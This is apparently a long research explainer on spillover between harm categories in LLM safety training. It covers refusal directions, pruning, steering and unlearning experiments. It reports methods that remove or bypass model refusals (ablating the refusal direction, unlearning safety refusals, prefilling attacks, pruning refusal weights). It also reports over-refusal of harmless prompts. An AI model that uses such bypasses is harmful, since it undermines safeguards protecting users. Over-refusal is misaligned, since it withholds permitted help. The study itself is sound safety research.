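# Spillover between harm categories as a test of whether harmlessness is one learned concept

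## Harm categories, refusal, and the question of one concept or many

Spillover between harm categories is a change in how a language model handles one kind of harmful request after an intervention aimed at another kind. Companies that build chatbots train them to decline requests for malware, hate speech, fraud schemes and much else, and sort these requests into harm categories. Suppose a researcher alters a model so that it stops writing malware, and then finds that it has stopped writing hate speech too. The two behaviours probably depend on some of the same mechanisms inside the model. These could represent a general concept of harm, or something much shallower, such as a tendency to produce an apology whenever a request contains suspicious wording.

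Spillover is called transfer when it is welcome and interference when it is not. A developer who trains a model to be more cautious about malware would welcome the same caution about hate speech, but not a new reluctance to discuss tax returns. In both cases, the pattern of spillover is evidence about what safety training taught the model.

### How models learn to decline

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict an enormous body of text, some of it harmful. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on smaller sets of chosen examples. In safety fine-tuning, each example pairs a harmful request with the response the developer wants, usually a refusal. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make this response more probable. *Llama 2* (2023) describes an early recipe from Meta. Meta fine-tuned the model on adversarial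 prompts with safe demonstrations, then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model scores the answers for safety and the language model learns to produce answers that score well.

Many developers now use direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler form of preference training. It takes pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and adjusts the weights to make the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the video company Bilibili used DPO on a small model. In the safety pairs, the chosen response was a refusal and the rejected response was the model's own earlier answer. Refusals written by people were improbable text for the model, and training it towards them inflated the refusal rate and made it lose skills it had already learned. Having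 the model write its own refusals avoided both problems. The wording of the refusals, and not only the choice of requests, therefore affected the model's behaviour.

Safety training can also cause over-refusal, where a model declines a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta tried to counter this by adding "borderline" prompts, which resemble adversarial ones but should get a helpful answer. Meta also wrote a guideline for the tone of refusals and required all new safety data to follow it. The model's refusals of malware and hate speech requests will therefore tend to sound alike, regardless of what it has learned about either category.

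OpenAI has since moved away from training models simply to comply or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave the company's o3 model two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. It fully answered the neutrally worded request but refused the one with slightly more suspicious wording. Their alternative, which went into GPT-5, scores each response from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness. The reward is the product of the two scores, so a seriously unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is. Every safety-related prompt in this training has a harm category, and each category has its own written specification of what counts as unsafe. *ALTSTEER* (2026) cites a growing line of similar work on responses that explain a refusal or offer a safer alternative. Safe-completion training makes spillover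 harder to measure, because a model can withhold dangerous detail without using any of the stock phrases that researchers count as refusals.

### Where the categories come from

Three collections of harmful prompts supply most of the categories that matter here.

| Collection | Harm categories | One entry is | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI | 11 | a harmful request | 330 requests, 30 per category |
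| CatQA | 11, each with 5 subcategories | a harmful question | 550 questions, 50 per category |
| BeaverTails | 14 | a question together with an answer | 99,734 distinct pairs, with about three labels each |

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, built HEx-PHI from the uses prohibited by OpenAI's and Meta's policies. Its eleven categories are illegal activity, child abuse content, hate/harassment/violence, malware, physical harm, economic harm, fraud and deception, adult content, political campaigning, privacy violation, and tailored financial advice. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, adopted the same categories for CatQA and wrote ten questions for each subcategory with the help of a language model that had no safety training.

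*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) takes its fourteen harm categories from earlier research on harmful output. It labels each question and answer as a unit, whereas HEx-PHI and CatQA label only the request. In BeaverTails, a request for malware followed by a responsible answer can therefore count as safe.

The eleven policy categories record what two companies chose to prohibit in 2023, rather than a theory of harm. The companies' policies differed in places. OpenAI's covered economic harm and political campaigning, but Qi and colleagues found no matching entry for either in Meta's policy for Llama 2. The researchers also left out three uses that OpenAI restricted (legal advice, medical advice and high-risk government decisions) because the models they tested mostly complied with such requests anyway.

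Some of what remains is restricted but not plainly harmful. CatQA has subcategories for retirement planning, debt management, lobbying and adult-themed humour. A company may sensibly forbid its chatbot to give personal financial advice because no qualified person has reviewed it, but that does not put a pension question in the same moral class as ransomware. Even prompts written to be harmful can be more foolish than wicked. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) includes among its harmful financial prompts a request for a plan to put all of one's savings into a single meme stock.

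If an intervention on malware leaves financial advice untouched, the model may well have a single concept of harm that doesn't include financial advice, which complicates the test. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) avoid part of this difficulty by using only five HEx-PHI categories that they regard as genuinely harmful: malware, physical harm, privacy violation, hate speech and adult content. Including adult content is debatable, since much of it is legal.

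The categories also overlap. CatQA lists weapons under illegal activity and weapon making under physical harm. It puts identity theft under fraud, but its sample question for financial fraud, a subcategory of economic harm, is also about identity theft. In BeaverTails, a pair can have several labels, and the hate speech and discrimination labels have a correlation of 0.408. Annotators' agreement on whether a pair was safe or unsafe was only about 82%.

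The sample questions that Bhardwaj and colleagues print also share wording. All 55 begin with "How can I", and several end with "without getting caught". A model could learn to respond to phrases like these without learning anything about harm.

### Four abilities that are easy to confuse

Recognising that a request is harmful, explaining why, refusing it, and producing the harmful content are separate abilities, and a model can have some of them without the others. People conflate these abilities when they say that a safe model "knows" malware is harmful and "therefore" refuses to write it. Orgad and colleagues measure each one separately. They score recognition by the model's accuracy in telling harmful requests from benign ones, judge explanations with another language model, and detect refusals by looking for characteristic phrases. For production they use StrongREJECT, an automatic grader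 that scores a response between 0 and 1 according to whether the model complied and whether the answer is specific enough to be useful.

Experiments directly support the separation between recognising harm and refusing. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), asked models whether a harmless instruction could cause harm. Shifting a model's internal activations towards the pattern typical of harmful requests tended to change its answer from "No" to "Certainly". The answer mostly stayed "No" when they shifted the activations towards the pattern typical of refusals, even though that same shift makes a model decline ordinary requests. *HARC* (2026) likewise reports that harmfulness and refusal are separable inside safety-trained models.

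The two abilities also seem to arise at different times. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, followed the open model OLMo-3 through its training and found that its representation of moral content formed during pretraining, while the mechanism behind refusal mostly formed afterwards. Removing refusal changed the model's moral judgement score by only 0.02. That experiment covers one seven-billion-parameter model, and in a second model, Llama, refusal appeared to draw on moral content more broadly.

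A spillover result about one ability does not settle questions about the others. If training a model to refuse requests for malware also makes it refuse requests for hate speech, the two refusals may have a common trigger while the model represents the two harms quite differently. If a model stops producing both, it may have lost some ability to write harmful text, or it may only have become more likely to refuse.

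### The interventions

Experiments on spillover change something about one category and watch another. Malware and hate speech can serve as the pair throughout.

**Activations and directions.** As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token, a token being a word or part of a word. That list is the activation, and one can picture it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in this space usually comes from a subtraction of averages:

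malware direction = mean activation on malware requests − mean activation on harmless requests

The choice of harmless requests matters a great deal. Park and colleagues pair each harmful request with a harmless one that is close in topic and form, matching, for example, a request to code a virus that deletes files with a request to code a tool that backs them up. In one set of experiments, *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (2024) instead compares CatQA questions with general instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset of everyday tasks. A direction from that comparison may reflect the subject and phrasing of the harmful questions as well as their harmfulness.

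To steer a model, a researcher adds a multiple of a direction to its activations while it processes a prompt. The model then continues its computation from *x* + *αv*, where *x* is the original activation, *v* is the malware direction, and *α* sets the strength. If this made the model treat a friendly question about an ethnic group's history as harmful, the malware direction would contain something broader than malware.

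**Ablation** removes a component of a model to see what depended on it. To ablate a direction, researchers subtract the part of each activation that lies along it. If the model can no longer recognise hate speech after researchers remove the malware direction, recognition of the two relied on something in common. Researchers also ablate refusal to test whether a model can still produce harmful content.

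**Pruning** permanently sets chosen weights to zero. Engineers usually do this to make models smaller, but Orgad and colleagues use it much as neurologists use brain lesions. They estimate how much removing each weight would lower the probability of a harmful answer, set aside the weights that also matter for ordinary tasks, and prune the highest-scoring of the rest. Choosing the weights using malware examples and then testing the pruned model on hate speech measures spillover. Orgad and colleagues point out that such a result shows the weights are necessary for the behaviour, but not that they are sufficient.

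Researchers can also use fine-tuning, the method that makes a model safe, to test whether training on one harm category affects behavior in another. For example, they can train a model on malware examples alone, either to refuse them or to answer them, and then test it on hate speech.

Unlearning is training that lowers the probability of chosen outputs, which can be either harmful answers or refusals. For example, it can make a model less likely to write malware, or less likely to refuse malware requests. Researchers can use refusal unlearning to test whether weakening refusals of malware requests also weakens refusals of hate speech. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports experiments of this kind, with cybersecurity as one of the targets. Some of them add a retain set, meaning examples mixed into training to preserve other behaviour. This retain set contains refusals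 from the other categories, which directly counteracts spillover, so a lack of spillover in those experiments could be due to the retain set.

Researchers can express the result of any of these experiments as a spillover ratio, which is the proportional change in hate speech divided by the proportional change in malware. Steering, ablation and pruning require access to a model's internals, so researchers outside the large companies use them on models with public weights, such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma. These models are smaller and older than the leading commercial systems.

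### Three views of what the model learned

The three main views all allow for some spillover from malware to hate speech but differ on its source. On the one-concept view, safety training gives the model a single general representation of harm that covers both malware and hate speech, so changing it affects every category. On the surface-cue view, harmful prompts and answers from different categories happen to share features of wording, format or dataset, and interventions spread because they act on those features rather than on harm itself. On the shared-core view, the model represents harm with one component shared by all categories and another specific to each, so an intervention on malware carries over only partly to hate speech.

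## What a spillover result can and cannot show

All three views allow for spillover from malware to hate speech, so finding it does not favour any of them. To choose between them, researchers need to know how large the spillover is and what mechanism produces it.

### The transfer matrix and the spillover ratio

A transfer matrix shows the spillover between every pair of categories. Each row is a category that researchers intervened on, each column is a category they measured afterwards, and each cell gives the resulting change. The diagonal cells show how well each intervention worked on its own target, and the other cells show spillover.

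The refusal unlearning experiments in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* provide a small example. The researchers trained one version of Mistral, an open model with seven billion parameters, to stop refusing cybersecurity requests. They trained another to stop refusing requests in a broad category called "safety", which they assembled from four public test sets. The table gives the percentage of requests that each version refused.

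| Version of Mistral | Cybersecurity | Safety | Bias | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 67 | 94 | 96.5 | 28 |
| Cybersecurity refusals unlearned | 6 | 64 | 94.5 | 28 |
| Safety refusals unlearned | 10 | 36.55 | 39.5 | 9.5 |

The spillover ratio puts these changes on a common scale by dividing the proportional change in the measured category by that in the targeted one. Unlearning cybersecurity refusals cut them by 91% and safety refusals by 32%, for a ratio of 0.35. The ratio for bias was 0.02. Unlearning safety refusals cut cybersecurity refusals by 85%, more than the 61% cut in safety refusals themselves, for a ratio of 1.39.

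Published matrices differ in layout and in what their cells contain. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) describes a method that edits a small part of a model's weights to make it refuse requests in one harm category. Its matrices have the edited category in the columns and the measured category in the rows, and the cells contain refusal rates rather than changes in those rates. A high rate off the diagonal therefore indicates spillover only to the extent that it exceeds the unmodified model's rate for the measured category.

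### Two explanations with the same ratio

The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a request can have four features: it is harmful, it concerns malware (category A), it concerns hate speech (category B), or it contains a telltale wording such as "without getting caught". A model that responds to harm and ignores wording would represent typical requests from the two categories like this:

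A = (1, 1, 0, 0)
B = (1, 0, 1, 0)

Suppose the model's tendency to refuse a request is a weighted sum of the request's features. Training it to refuse a malware request raises the weight of each feature in that request. Its tendency to refuse any request then rises in proportion to the dot product of the two requests' feature vectors, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For malware this is A·A = 2, and for hate speech it is A·B = 1. If the model was equally inclined to refuse both at the start, the spillover ratio is 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5.

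Now take a model that responds to the wording and has no representation of harm:

A = (0, 1, 0, 1)
B = (0, 0, 1, 1)

Again A·A = 2 and A·B = 1, so the ratio is 0.5. The two models would produce the same transfer matrix, although only one of them has learned anything about harm.

A larger ratio would not settle the matter either, because it would indicate how much the two categories have in common inside the model, but not what they have in common. If the shared feature has strength *s* and the category feature has strength *c*, the ratio is *s*² ÷ (*s*² + *c*²). This approaches 1 as *c* becomes small relative to *s*, whether the shared feature is harm or a turn of phrase.

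Real models are more complicated than a weighted sum of four features, but a similar rule holds for small training steps. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives an equation for how training on one prompt changes a model's prediction for another. To a first approximation, the change depends on the dot products of the two prompts' gradients, which measure how each weight influences the model's output for each prompt. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes this term as a measure of similarity between examples and reports that it stays fairly stable during training. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the overall pattern of these similarities barely changes when language models are fine-tuned, with a cosine above 0.99 between the initial pattern and later ones. A cosine of 1 means that two patterns point the same way, and 0 that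 they are unrelated. The toy model is therefore a reasonable guide to fine-tuning, but less so to pruning, which changes weights abruptly.

The Mistral ratios were 0.35 one way and 1.39 the other, even though the dot product is the same in either order. The ratio from A to B divides the dot product by A·A, and the ratio from B to A divides it by B·B, so a category with stronger features will appear to transfer less. Other measures can also differ by direction, so a result in one direction can't be assumed to hold in the other. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), probes (simple classifiers that read a model's activations) trained on safety refusals detected refusals due to missing knowledge with an accuracy of 0.80 to 0.86. Probes trained on missing-knowledge refusals detected safety refusals with an accuracy of only 0.58 to 0.63.

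### Separating harm from wording

To tell the two toy models apart, a researcher has to vary harm and wording independently. After training on malware refusals, the models would respond to three kinds of test prompt as follows. Each number is the effect relative to the effect on malware prompts.

| Test prompt | Model that uses harm | Model that uses wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful hate speech request, old wording | 0.5 | 0.5 |
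| Harmful hate speech request, new wording | 0.5 | 0 |
| Harmless request, old wording | 0 | 0.5 |

To test whether spillover comes from shared wording, a researcher could request a hateful speech as a plain instruction, without "How can I" or any mention of getting caught. The researcher could also put a harmless request in the original wording, such as "How can I plan a surprise party without getting caught?" If training a model to refuse malware requests also makes it refuse to help with the party, the wording accounts for at least some of the spillover.

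The harmless request must also be unrelated to malware. A harmless question about antivirus software has the malware feature, so it would show an effect of 0.5 even in the model that uses harm. A researcher who tested only such questions could mistake a response to the topic for a response to the wording.

A real model may well use both harm and wording. If it gives them equal strength, the vectors become A = (1, 1, 0, 1) and B = (1, 0, 1, 1), and the ordinary spillover ratio rises to 0.67. Changing the wording lowers the ratio to 0.33, and the harmless request in the old wording also gives 0.33. The two tests can therefore detect whether each feature contributes and estimate how much.

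Rewording a prompt can also hide the harm in it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about erasing evidence from a crime scene. The model refused the plain version on safety grounds, but asked for clarification when the question was vaguely about getting rid of "the stuff" before "they" arrive. An effect of zero on a reworded prompt could mean that the model no longer recognised the request as harmful, so a researcher should check this separately before concluding that the model relies on wording.

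Some existing test sets suit this work better than others. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that look similar, such as a question about how to "annihilate" bed bugs. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) transferred probes between models, fitting them on seven XSTest categories and testing them on an eighth whose surface features were absent from the fitting data. It repeated the test on BeaverTails, where the transferred probe separated harmful from harmless text almost perfectly in all 14 categories. This contrast is too easy to show much about whether one category is harder than another.

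### How a shared baseline makes unrelated categories look alike

Researchers often compare the directions for different categories instead of retraining a model on each one. The subtraction that produces these directions can by itself give the malware and hate speech directions a high cosine similarity, so a high value doesn't show that the model represents the two harms in a similar way.

Another illustration shows how. Let **a** be the mean activation on malware requests, **b** the mean on hate speech requests, and **h** the mean on a single set of harmless requests. Assume that the three are entirely unrelated, meaning that each is at right angles to the others, and that all have the same length *L*. The malware direction is **a** − **h** and the hate speech direction is **b** − **h**. Their dot product is

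(**a** − **h**)·(**b** − **h**) = **a**·**b** − **a**·**h** − **b**·**h** + **h**·**h** = 0 − 0 − 0 + *L*² = *L*²

Each direction has length √2 *L*, so the cosine is *L*² ÷ (2*L*²) = 0.5. The three means are the corners of an equilateral triangle, and the two directions are the sides that meet at the harmless corner. The angle between them is therefore 60 degrees, even though malware and hate speech have nothing in common.

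The size of the artefact depends on the length of the baseline mean **h**. The cosine rises to 0.8 if **h** is twice as long as the other two means, and falls to 0.2 if it is half as long. Real means will also have much in common, because all the prompts are in the same language. Anything all three means share cancels in the subtraction, so the calculation applies to what is left.

Cosines are usually judged against those of random directions, but this comparison does not correct for the problem, because two directions with the same baseline are not independent. Two random directions in a space with *d* dimensions have an average cosine of 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√*d*. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) puts this standard deviation at 0.016 to 0.020 for the models it covers. The cosine of 0.5 that unrelated categories produce in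 the example above would therefore be at least 25 standard deviations from chance.

Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, found a large effect of this kind in directions for mathematical concepts such as groups and metric spaces. Directions computed by subtracting a single baseline shared a large component, which Gangloff removed by subtracting the mean of all the concepts instead. For harm categories, the same correction would remove any real general concept of harm along with the artefact, so it can show which categories are unusually close to each other but not whether they all share something.

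Evidence from refusal directions is more mixed. Joad and colleagues computed 11 directions in the model Gemma for different kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete questions and of requests beyond the model's abilities. Ten used the same pool of harmless prompts as their baseline, and typical cosines were 0.4 to 0.6, which is about what the artefact alone could produce. The XSTest direction had its own harmless prompts, and its cosines with the four directions unrelated to safety were only −0.06 to 0.24. This looks like the effect of removing the shared baseline. But a general safety direction that used the common pool had cosines of 0.13 to 0.31 with the same four, so the artefact cannot have been equally strong throughout. The artefact also doesn't easily explain the cosine of 0.72 between XSTest and assistance with crime, since the two had different baselines.

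A shared baseline also complicates the finding that harm is nearly one-dimensional. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a probe for each of CatQA's 55 subcategories, always using Alpaca prompts as the harmless examples. In all but one layer of Llama, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation in the probes' weights. The shared baseline alone would not produce so high a figure, since with 55 unrelated means and a baseline of equal length, the dominant direction would account for about 51%. But CatQA's questions also resemble each other in form and differ from Alpaca's everyday instructions, and a probe could use that difference for every subcategory. The probes' average accuracy fell from 0.90 on held-out prompts from the same sources to 0.65 on harmful requests and mathematics problems from elsewhere, so some of what they had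 learned was apparently specific to the two collections.

The most direct control is to give each category its own harmless prompts, matched in topic and form, as Park and colleagues do. Where that is impractical, researchers can measure the artefact. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recommends comparing a similarity score with the scores that remain after random shuffling, instead of with zero. For harm directions, a suitable comparison would keep the shared baseline. Researchers could compute directions for unrelated harmless topics, such as cooking and astronomy, against the same harmless prompts, then check whether the malware and hate speech directions are more similar to each other than the cooking and astronomy directions are.

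The artefact can affect behaviour as well as geometry. Steering with **a** − **h** pushes activations both towards malware requests and away from ordinary harmless ones. If a model tends to refuse anything sufficiently unlike an ordinary request, steering this way will increase refusals in every category for reasons unrelated to malware.

### Other confounds and their controls

Some prompts belong to two categories. A request for malware that steals personal data concerns both malware and privacy, so training on it could change how the model responds to privacy requests without any spillover between the categories. Orgad and colleagues remove such prompts from the data for one category before testing another, which is the appropriate control. This control is harder to apply to a catch-all category such as "safety" in the Mistral experiments, because it may overlap with several others.

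General damage to a model can also look like spillover. A model that can no longer write coherent text will produce neither malware nor hate speech. Researchers therefore test abilities that the intervention should not affect. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* kept only versions whose score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had fallen by less than 3%. Researchers can also test a random intervention of the same size. Orgad and colleagues pruned random weights of matching magnitude, and Park and colleagues steered with random directions, to confirm that the disturbance alone did not cause the effect.

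A general change in willingness to refuse would not show up in exam scores. After Qwen unlearned its safety refusals, its MMLU score barely changed, from 71.7 to 71.5, but its refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts fell from 51.5% to 10.5%. The model may have become less sensitive to alarming words, or less inclined to refuse anything. Testing it on requests that it should decline for reasons unrelated to harm, such as a question about a picture that nobody attached, would help distinguish these possibilities.

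Interventions on different categories may also differ in strength. In the Mistral experiments, unlearning removed 91% of the targeted refusals for cybersecurity but 61% for safety. The spillover ratio corrects for this only if the side effect grows in proportion to the intended effect, and at high strengths it may not. Joad and colleagues steered Gemma along their 11 refusal directions at several strengths. At a strength of 30, refusals of harmless prompts ranged from 38% to 82% depending on the direction. At 100, the range narrowed to between 88% and 100%. Experiments can control for this by testing several strengths and comparing categories at points where their targets have changed by the same amount. Park and colleagues scale all their directions within a model to a common length, but these may still have unequal effects on their targets.

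Counting refusals by keyword introduces errors. Park and colleagues treat any response containing phrases such as "I can't" or "advise against" as a refusal, and acknowledge that this may miss some refusal behaviour. It can also overcount them. Joad and colleagues reproduce a response that first declines to give specific pest control advice and then offers general information about bed bugs. Their three human annotators disagreed about whether this was a refusal. On responses where the annotators agreed, phrase matching gave the same answer 90.0% of the time, and a trained classifier 96.3% of the time.

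Errors in detecting refusals matter most when they differ between categories. If a model usually declines malware requests with "I can't" but redirects hateful requests without a stock phrase, an intervention that changes only the phrase will seem to affect malware alone. Unlearning can also change the form of a refusal, as when one version of Qwen began to write its refusals as computer code. A trained classifier that people have checked on a sample from every category is therefore a better measure than a list of phrases. Experiments that measure harmful answers rather than refusals need a graded score such as StrongREJECT.

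The remaining confound is that refusal rates cannot go above 100% or below zero. The unmodified Mistral refused every toxicity prompt in its test set, and still refused 99% after unlearning cybersecurity refusals. This could mean that there was no spillover, or that the model became much less cautious but was still cautious enough to refuse almost every prompt. Low starting rates cause a different problem. Mistral initially refused only 22.8% of requests for sensitive content, so a change of a few percentage points is proportionally large and makes the ratio unstable.

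Ceiling effects are common in tests of refusal. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined four sets of harmful prompts from a public safety leaderboard covering 81 models. The average pass rate on three of them was between 0.92 and 0.94. The fourth, HarmBench, had more room for change, with a pass rate of 0.67, but its score combined different behaviours. Three separate scores, for direct requests, requests set in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text, predicted the models' results better than a single score. Whether a model reproduces a copyrighted text depends largely on whether it has memorised it, so a change in memory might appear as a change in refusal in a transfer matrix's copyright column.

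Researchers can avoid ceiling and floor effects by choosing prompts that the unmodified model refuses about half the time. They can also measure the probabilities the model assigns to the first word of its response, which may show a weakening tendency to refuse before any refusal disappears. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* includes such a measurement for Qwen. As the model unlearned its safety refusals, its first-word probabilities moved steadily further from the original model's in the other categories too.

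## The view that harmlessness is one learned concept

In a talk about the pruning experiments, Orgad (2026) stated the one-concept view in testable form. A model has a coherent concept of harm if some of its weights specialise in harmful content, if researchers can separate these from the weights behind its harmless abilities, and if the model uses the same specialised weights across very different domains. Such a model would connect building weapons with writing malware because both are harmful, although they differ on the surface.

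This view can be tested. If it is right, an intervention that changes how a model responds to malware requests should change its responses to hate speech requests about as much, and the effect should carry over to requests in another language. One reason to expect training to produce such a concept is that safety training rewards much the same response to every harmful request, so one general representation could replace a dozen separate ones.

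### One direction, fourteen languages

Early support for the view came from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues traced refusal to one direction in a model's activations. Ablating the direction stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This one direction controlled refusals in general, even though safety training could have produced a separate refusal mechanism for each harm category.

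A model could represent malware and hate speech separately and still refuse both through a single refusal direction.

Shared wording could also explain why one direction works for so many requests. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (NeurIPS 2025) makes this less likely. The researchers translated malicious and harmless English prompts to build a test set covering 14 languages. A refusal direction computed from English prompts bypassed refusals in the other languages almost perfectly, without further training. Directions transferred just as well when they were computed from other languages in which the model had learned to refuse. The researchers attribute this to the refusal directions being parallel across languages.

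Translation changes the tokens in a phrase like "without getting caught" but preserves much else about a prompt. A translated malware request still mentions secrecy, is still an instruction, and still differs in topic from the harmless prompts. If a model represents a sentence and its translation similarly, any of these features could carry over. The experiment also used translations of the same prompts in each language, so it tested transfer between languages and not between harm categories.

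### How the pruning method chooses weights

Orgad and colleagues found the strongest evidence for transfer between categories by intervening on the production of harmful answers rather than on refusal. Their main experiments use three safety-trained open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B (8, 14 and 32 billion parameters).

The method starts with AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The researchers used 412 of these to choose which weights to prune and kept another 100 for tuning the procedure. Because the models would refuse most of the requests, the researchers disabled refusal in a copy of each model and had the copy write the answers. They then calculated how improbable the original model found each answer:

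*L* = −log *p*(answer | request)

This quantity is the loss, and it is low when the model finds the answer probable. Every weight *W* in the model then receives an importance score:

*I* = *W* × ∂*L*/∂*W*

The gradient ∂*L*/∂*W* is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Setting the weight to zero changes it by −*W*, so the loss changes by roughly −*W* × ∂*L*/∂*W*, which is the score with its sign reversed. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of −0.1, so removing it would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer less probable. The weights with the most negative scores, averaged over all the answers, contribute most to harmful answers.

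Pruning methods usually ignore the sign of this score, because engineers who want a smaller model only need to know which weights matter. Without the sign, a weight that helps produce harmful answers looks the same as one that suppresses them. Orgad and colleagues confirmed that the sign matters by pruning weights with the opposite sign, which made the models more harmful.

Some weights that contribute to harmful answers also do ordinary work, such as keeping sentences grammatical. To protect these, the researchers scored every weight again on 412 harmless tasks from Alpaca, this time ignoring the sign so as to catch any weight with a large influence. The pruned set is a set difference:

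pruned weights = top-ranked for harmful answers − top-ranked for harmless tasks

The protected set was 10 to 18 times as large as the set of candidates for pruning. The remaining candidates made up about 0.0005% of the parameters, or some 40,000 of the model's eight billion. Orgad said a typical cut removed a hundred parameters or fewer from a matrix of about 4,000 by 4,000.

Removing these weights modestly reduced general ability. Llama's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, fell from 0.68 to 0.64, and its average on six reasoning and reading tests fell from 0.63 to 0.58. Qwen-14B had similar losses.

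### Pruning one category and testing another

To test whether the weights behind malware also support hate speech, Orgad and colleagues had another language model label every AdvBench request with all the categories it fits. They kept the malware requests that were not also labeled as hate speech, checked by hand that none involved it, and used only these requests to choose which weights to prune. They then tested on the hate speech requests in HEx-PHI, after removing any that involved malware.

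They ran a test only if at least 50 AdvBench requests remained after this filter, because pruning on fewer examples often damaged the model's general abilities. The transfer matrix therefore has gaps. The filter also depends on the category being tested, so the malware requests used when testing on hate speech differ somewhat from those used when testing on physical harm. As a result, each row of the matrix combines several slightly different interventions.

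Unmodified models refuse most harmful requests, which would leave little to measure, so the researchers attack the models before testing them. In prefilling, they write the first few words of a compliant answer and let the model continue from there. In a stronger attack, they also prune the weights responsible for refusal.

In all three models, pruning on any one category substantially reduced harmful answers in every other category tested. For example, when the researchers pruned Llama's malware weights, its answers to requests for hate speech, adult content and physical harm became less harmful too. These categories have little vocabulary in common, and the test requests came from a different collection than the one used for pruning.

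Under the stronger attack, pruning on all of AdvBench at once reduced Llama's StrongREJECT score on the five HEx-PHI categories from 0.67 to 0.35. On the same test, the pruned Qwen-14B scored 0.13 and the pruned Qwen-32B scored 0.46.

StrongREJECT gives low scores to both gibberish and refusals, so a fall in the score does not show which of them replaced the harmful answers. Orgad explained that the pruned Qwen-14B answered harmful requests with gibberish, while Qwen-32B stayed more coherent and scored higher partly for that reason. Qwen-14B's low score is therefore not evidence that it has a more unified concept of harm.

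The gibberish was specific to harmful requests rather than a sign of general damage. Under prefilling alone, the coherence rating of Qwen-14B's answers to harmful requests fell from 0.96 to 0.75 after pruning, while that of its trivia answers barely moved, from 0.94 to 0.93. The model could have lost an ability that all harmful answers depend on, as the one-concept view predicts, or the ability to continue a kind of text that it rarely produces.

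Pruning also had an effect in other languages, although AdvBench is in English. Orgad and colleagues translated harmful requests into nine languages, including Thai, Bengali and Swahili, and added an English instruction designed to defeat safety training. The table gives StrongREJECT scores averaged over these languages and English.

| Model | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.238 | 0.001 |
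| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.150 | 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.337 | 0.002 |

Pruning weights tied to particular English phrases in the requests could hardly produce reductions this large. But the attack leaves the refusal mechanism in place, so the pruned models may have refused more often. The result is therefore better evidence that the effect of pruning carries across languages than that it removed a single ability to write harmful text.

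### Overlap between the weight sets

The spillover could arise without any shared weights if removing one set of weights disrupted another set later in the computation. Orgad and colleagues therefore compared the sets directly using the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in either. Identical sets score 1, and sets with no weights in common score 0.

In all three models, the weight sets for harm categories consistently overlapped more with each other than with the set for trivia questions. The overlap with trivia was close to zero, as expected for unrelated sets this small. Two random selections of 40,000 weights from eight billion would share 0.2 weights on average, so even a modest overlap between malware and physical harm is far more than chance would produce.

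The comparison with trivia also controls for the effect of unusually large weights. The importance score includes the weight itself as a factor, so a few such weights might rank near the top for any kind of text. The malware and trivia sets would then overlap too.

Trivia is a lenient comparison because trivia answers are short and factual, while answers to AdvBench requests are often long sets of instructions. Two harm categories could overlap because both involve writing a guide. Comparing the malware weights with the weights for harmless guides, written by the same model at similar length, would be a stricter test.

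The overlap between sets of weights is also an imperfect guide to how behaviours depend on each other. When Orgad and colleagues compared the weights for producing, refusing, explaining and detecting harmful content, every pair of sets had a Jaccard index below 0.033. Pruning one set still affected some of the other abilities, so weights can matter to a behaviour without ranking among the most important for it.

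### The controls

Three further experiments test whether the reductions depend on having found the right weights. The first row of the table gives the main result for comparison.

| Weights pruned | Harmful answers | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked for harmful answers | Large reduction | Small loss |
| Random, matched in number and magnitude | No change | No change |
| Next-ranked for harmful answers | Smaller reduction | Greater loss in Llama, smaller loss in Qwen |
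| Top-ranked for trivia answers | Decline along with trivia accuracy | Declines |

For the random control, Orgad and colleagues selected the same number of weights from each part of the model and matched the distribution of their magnitudes. Neither harmfulness nor general ability changed noticeably across three draws. Most weights in a model of this size make little difference, so the reductions must depend on which weights the method selects.

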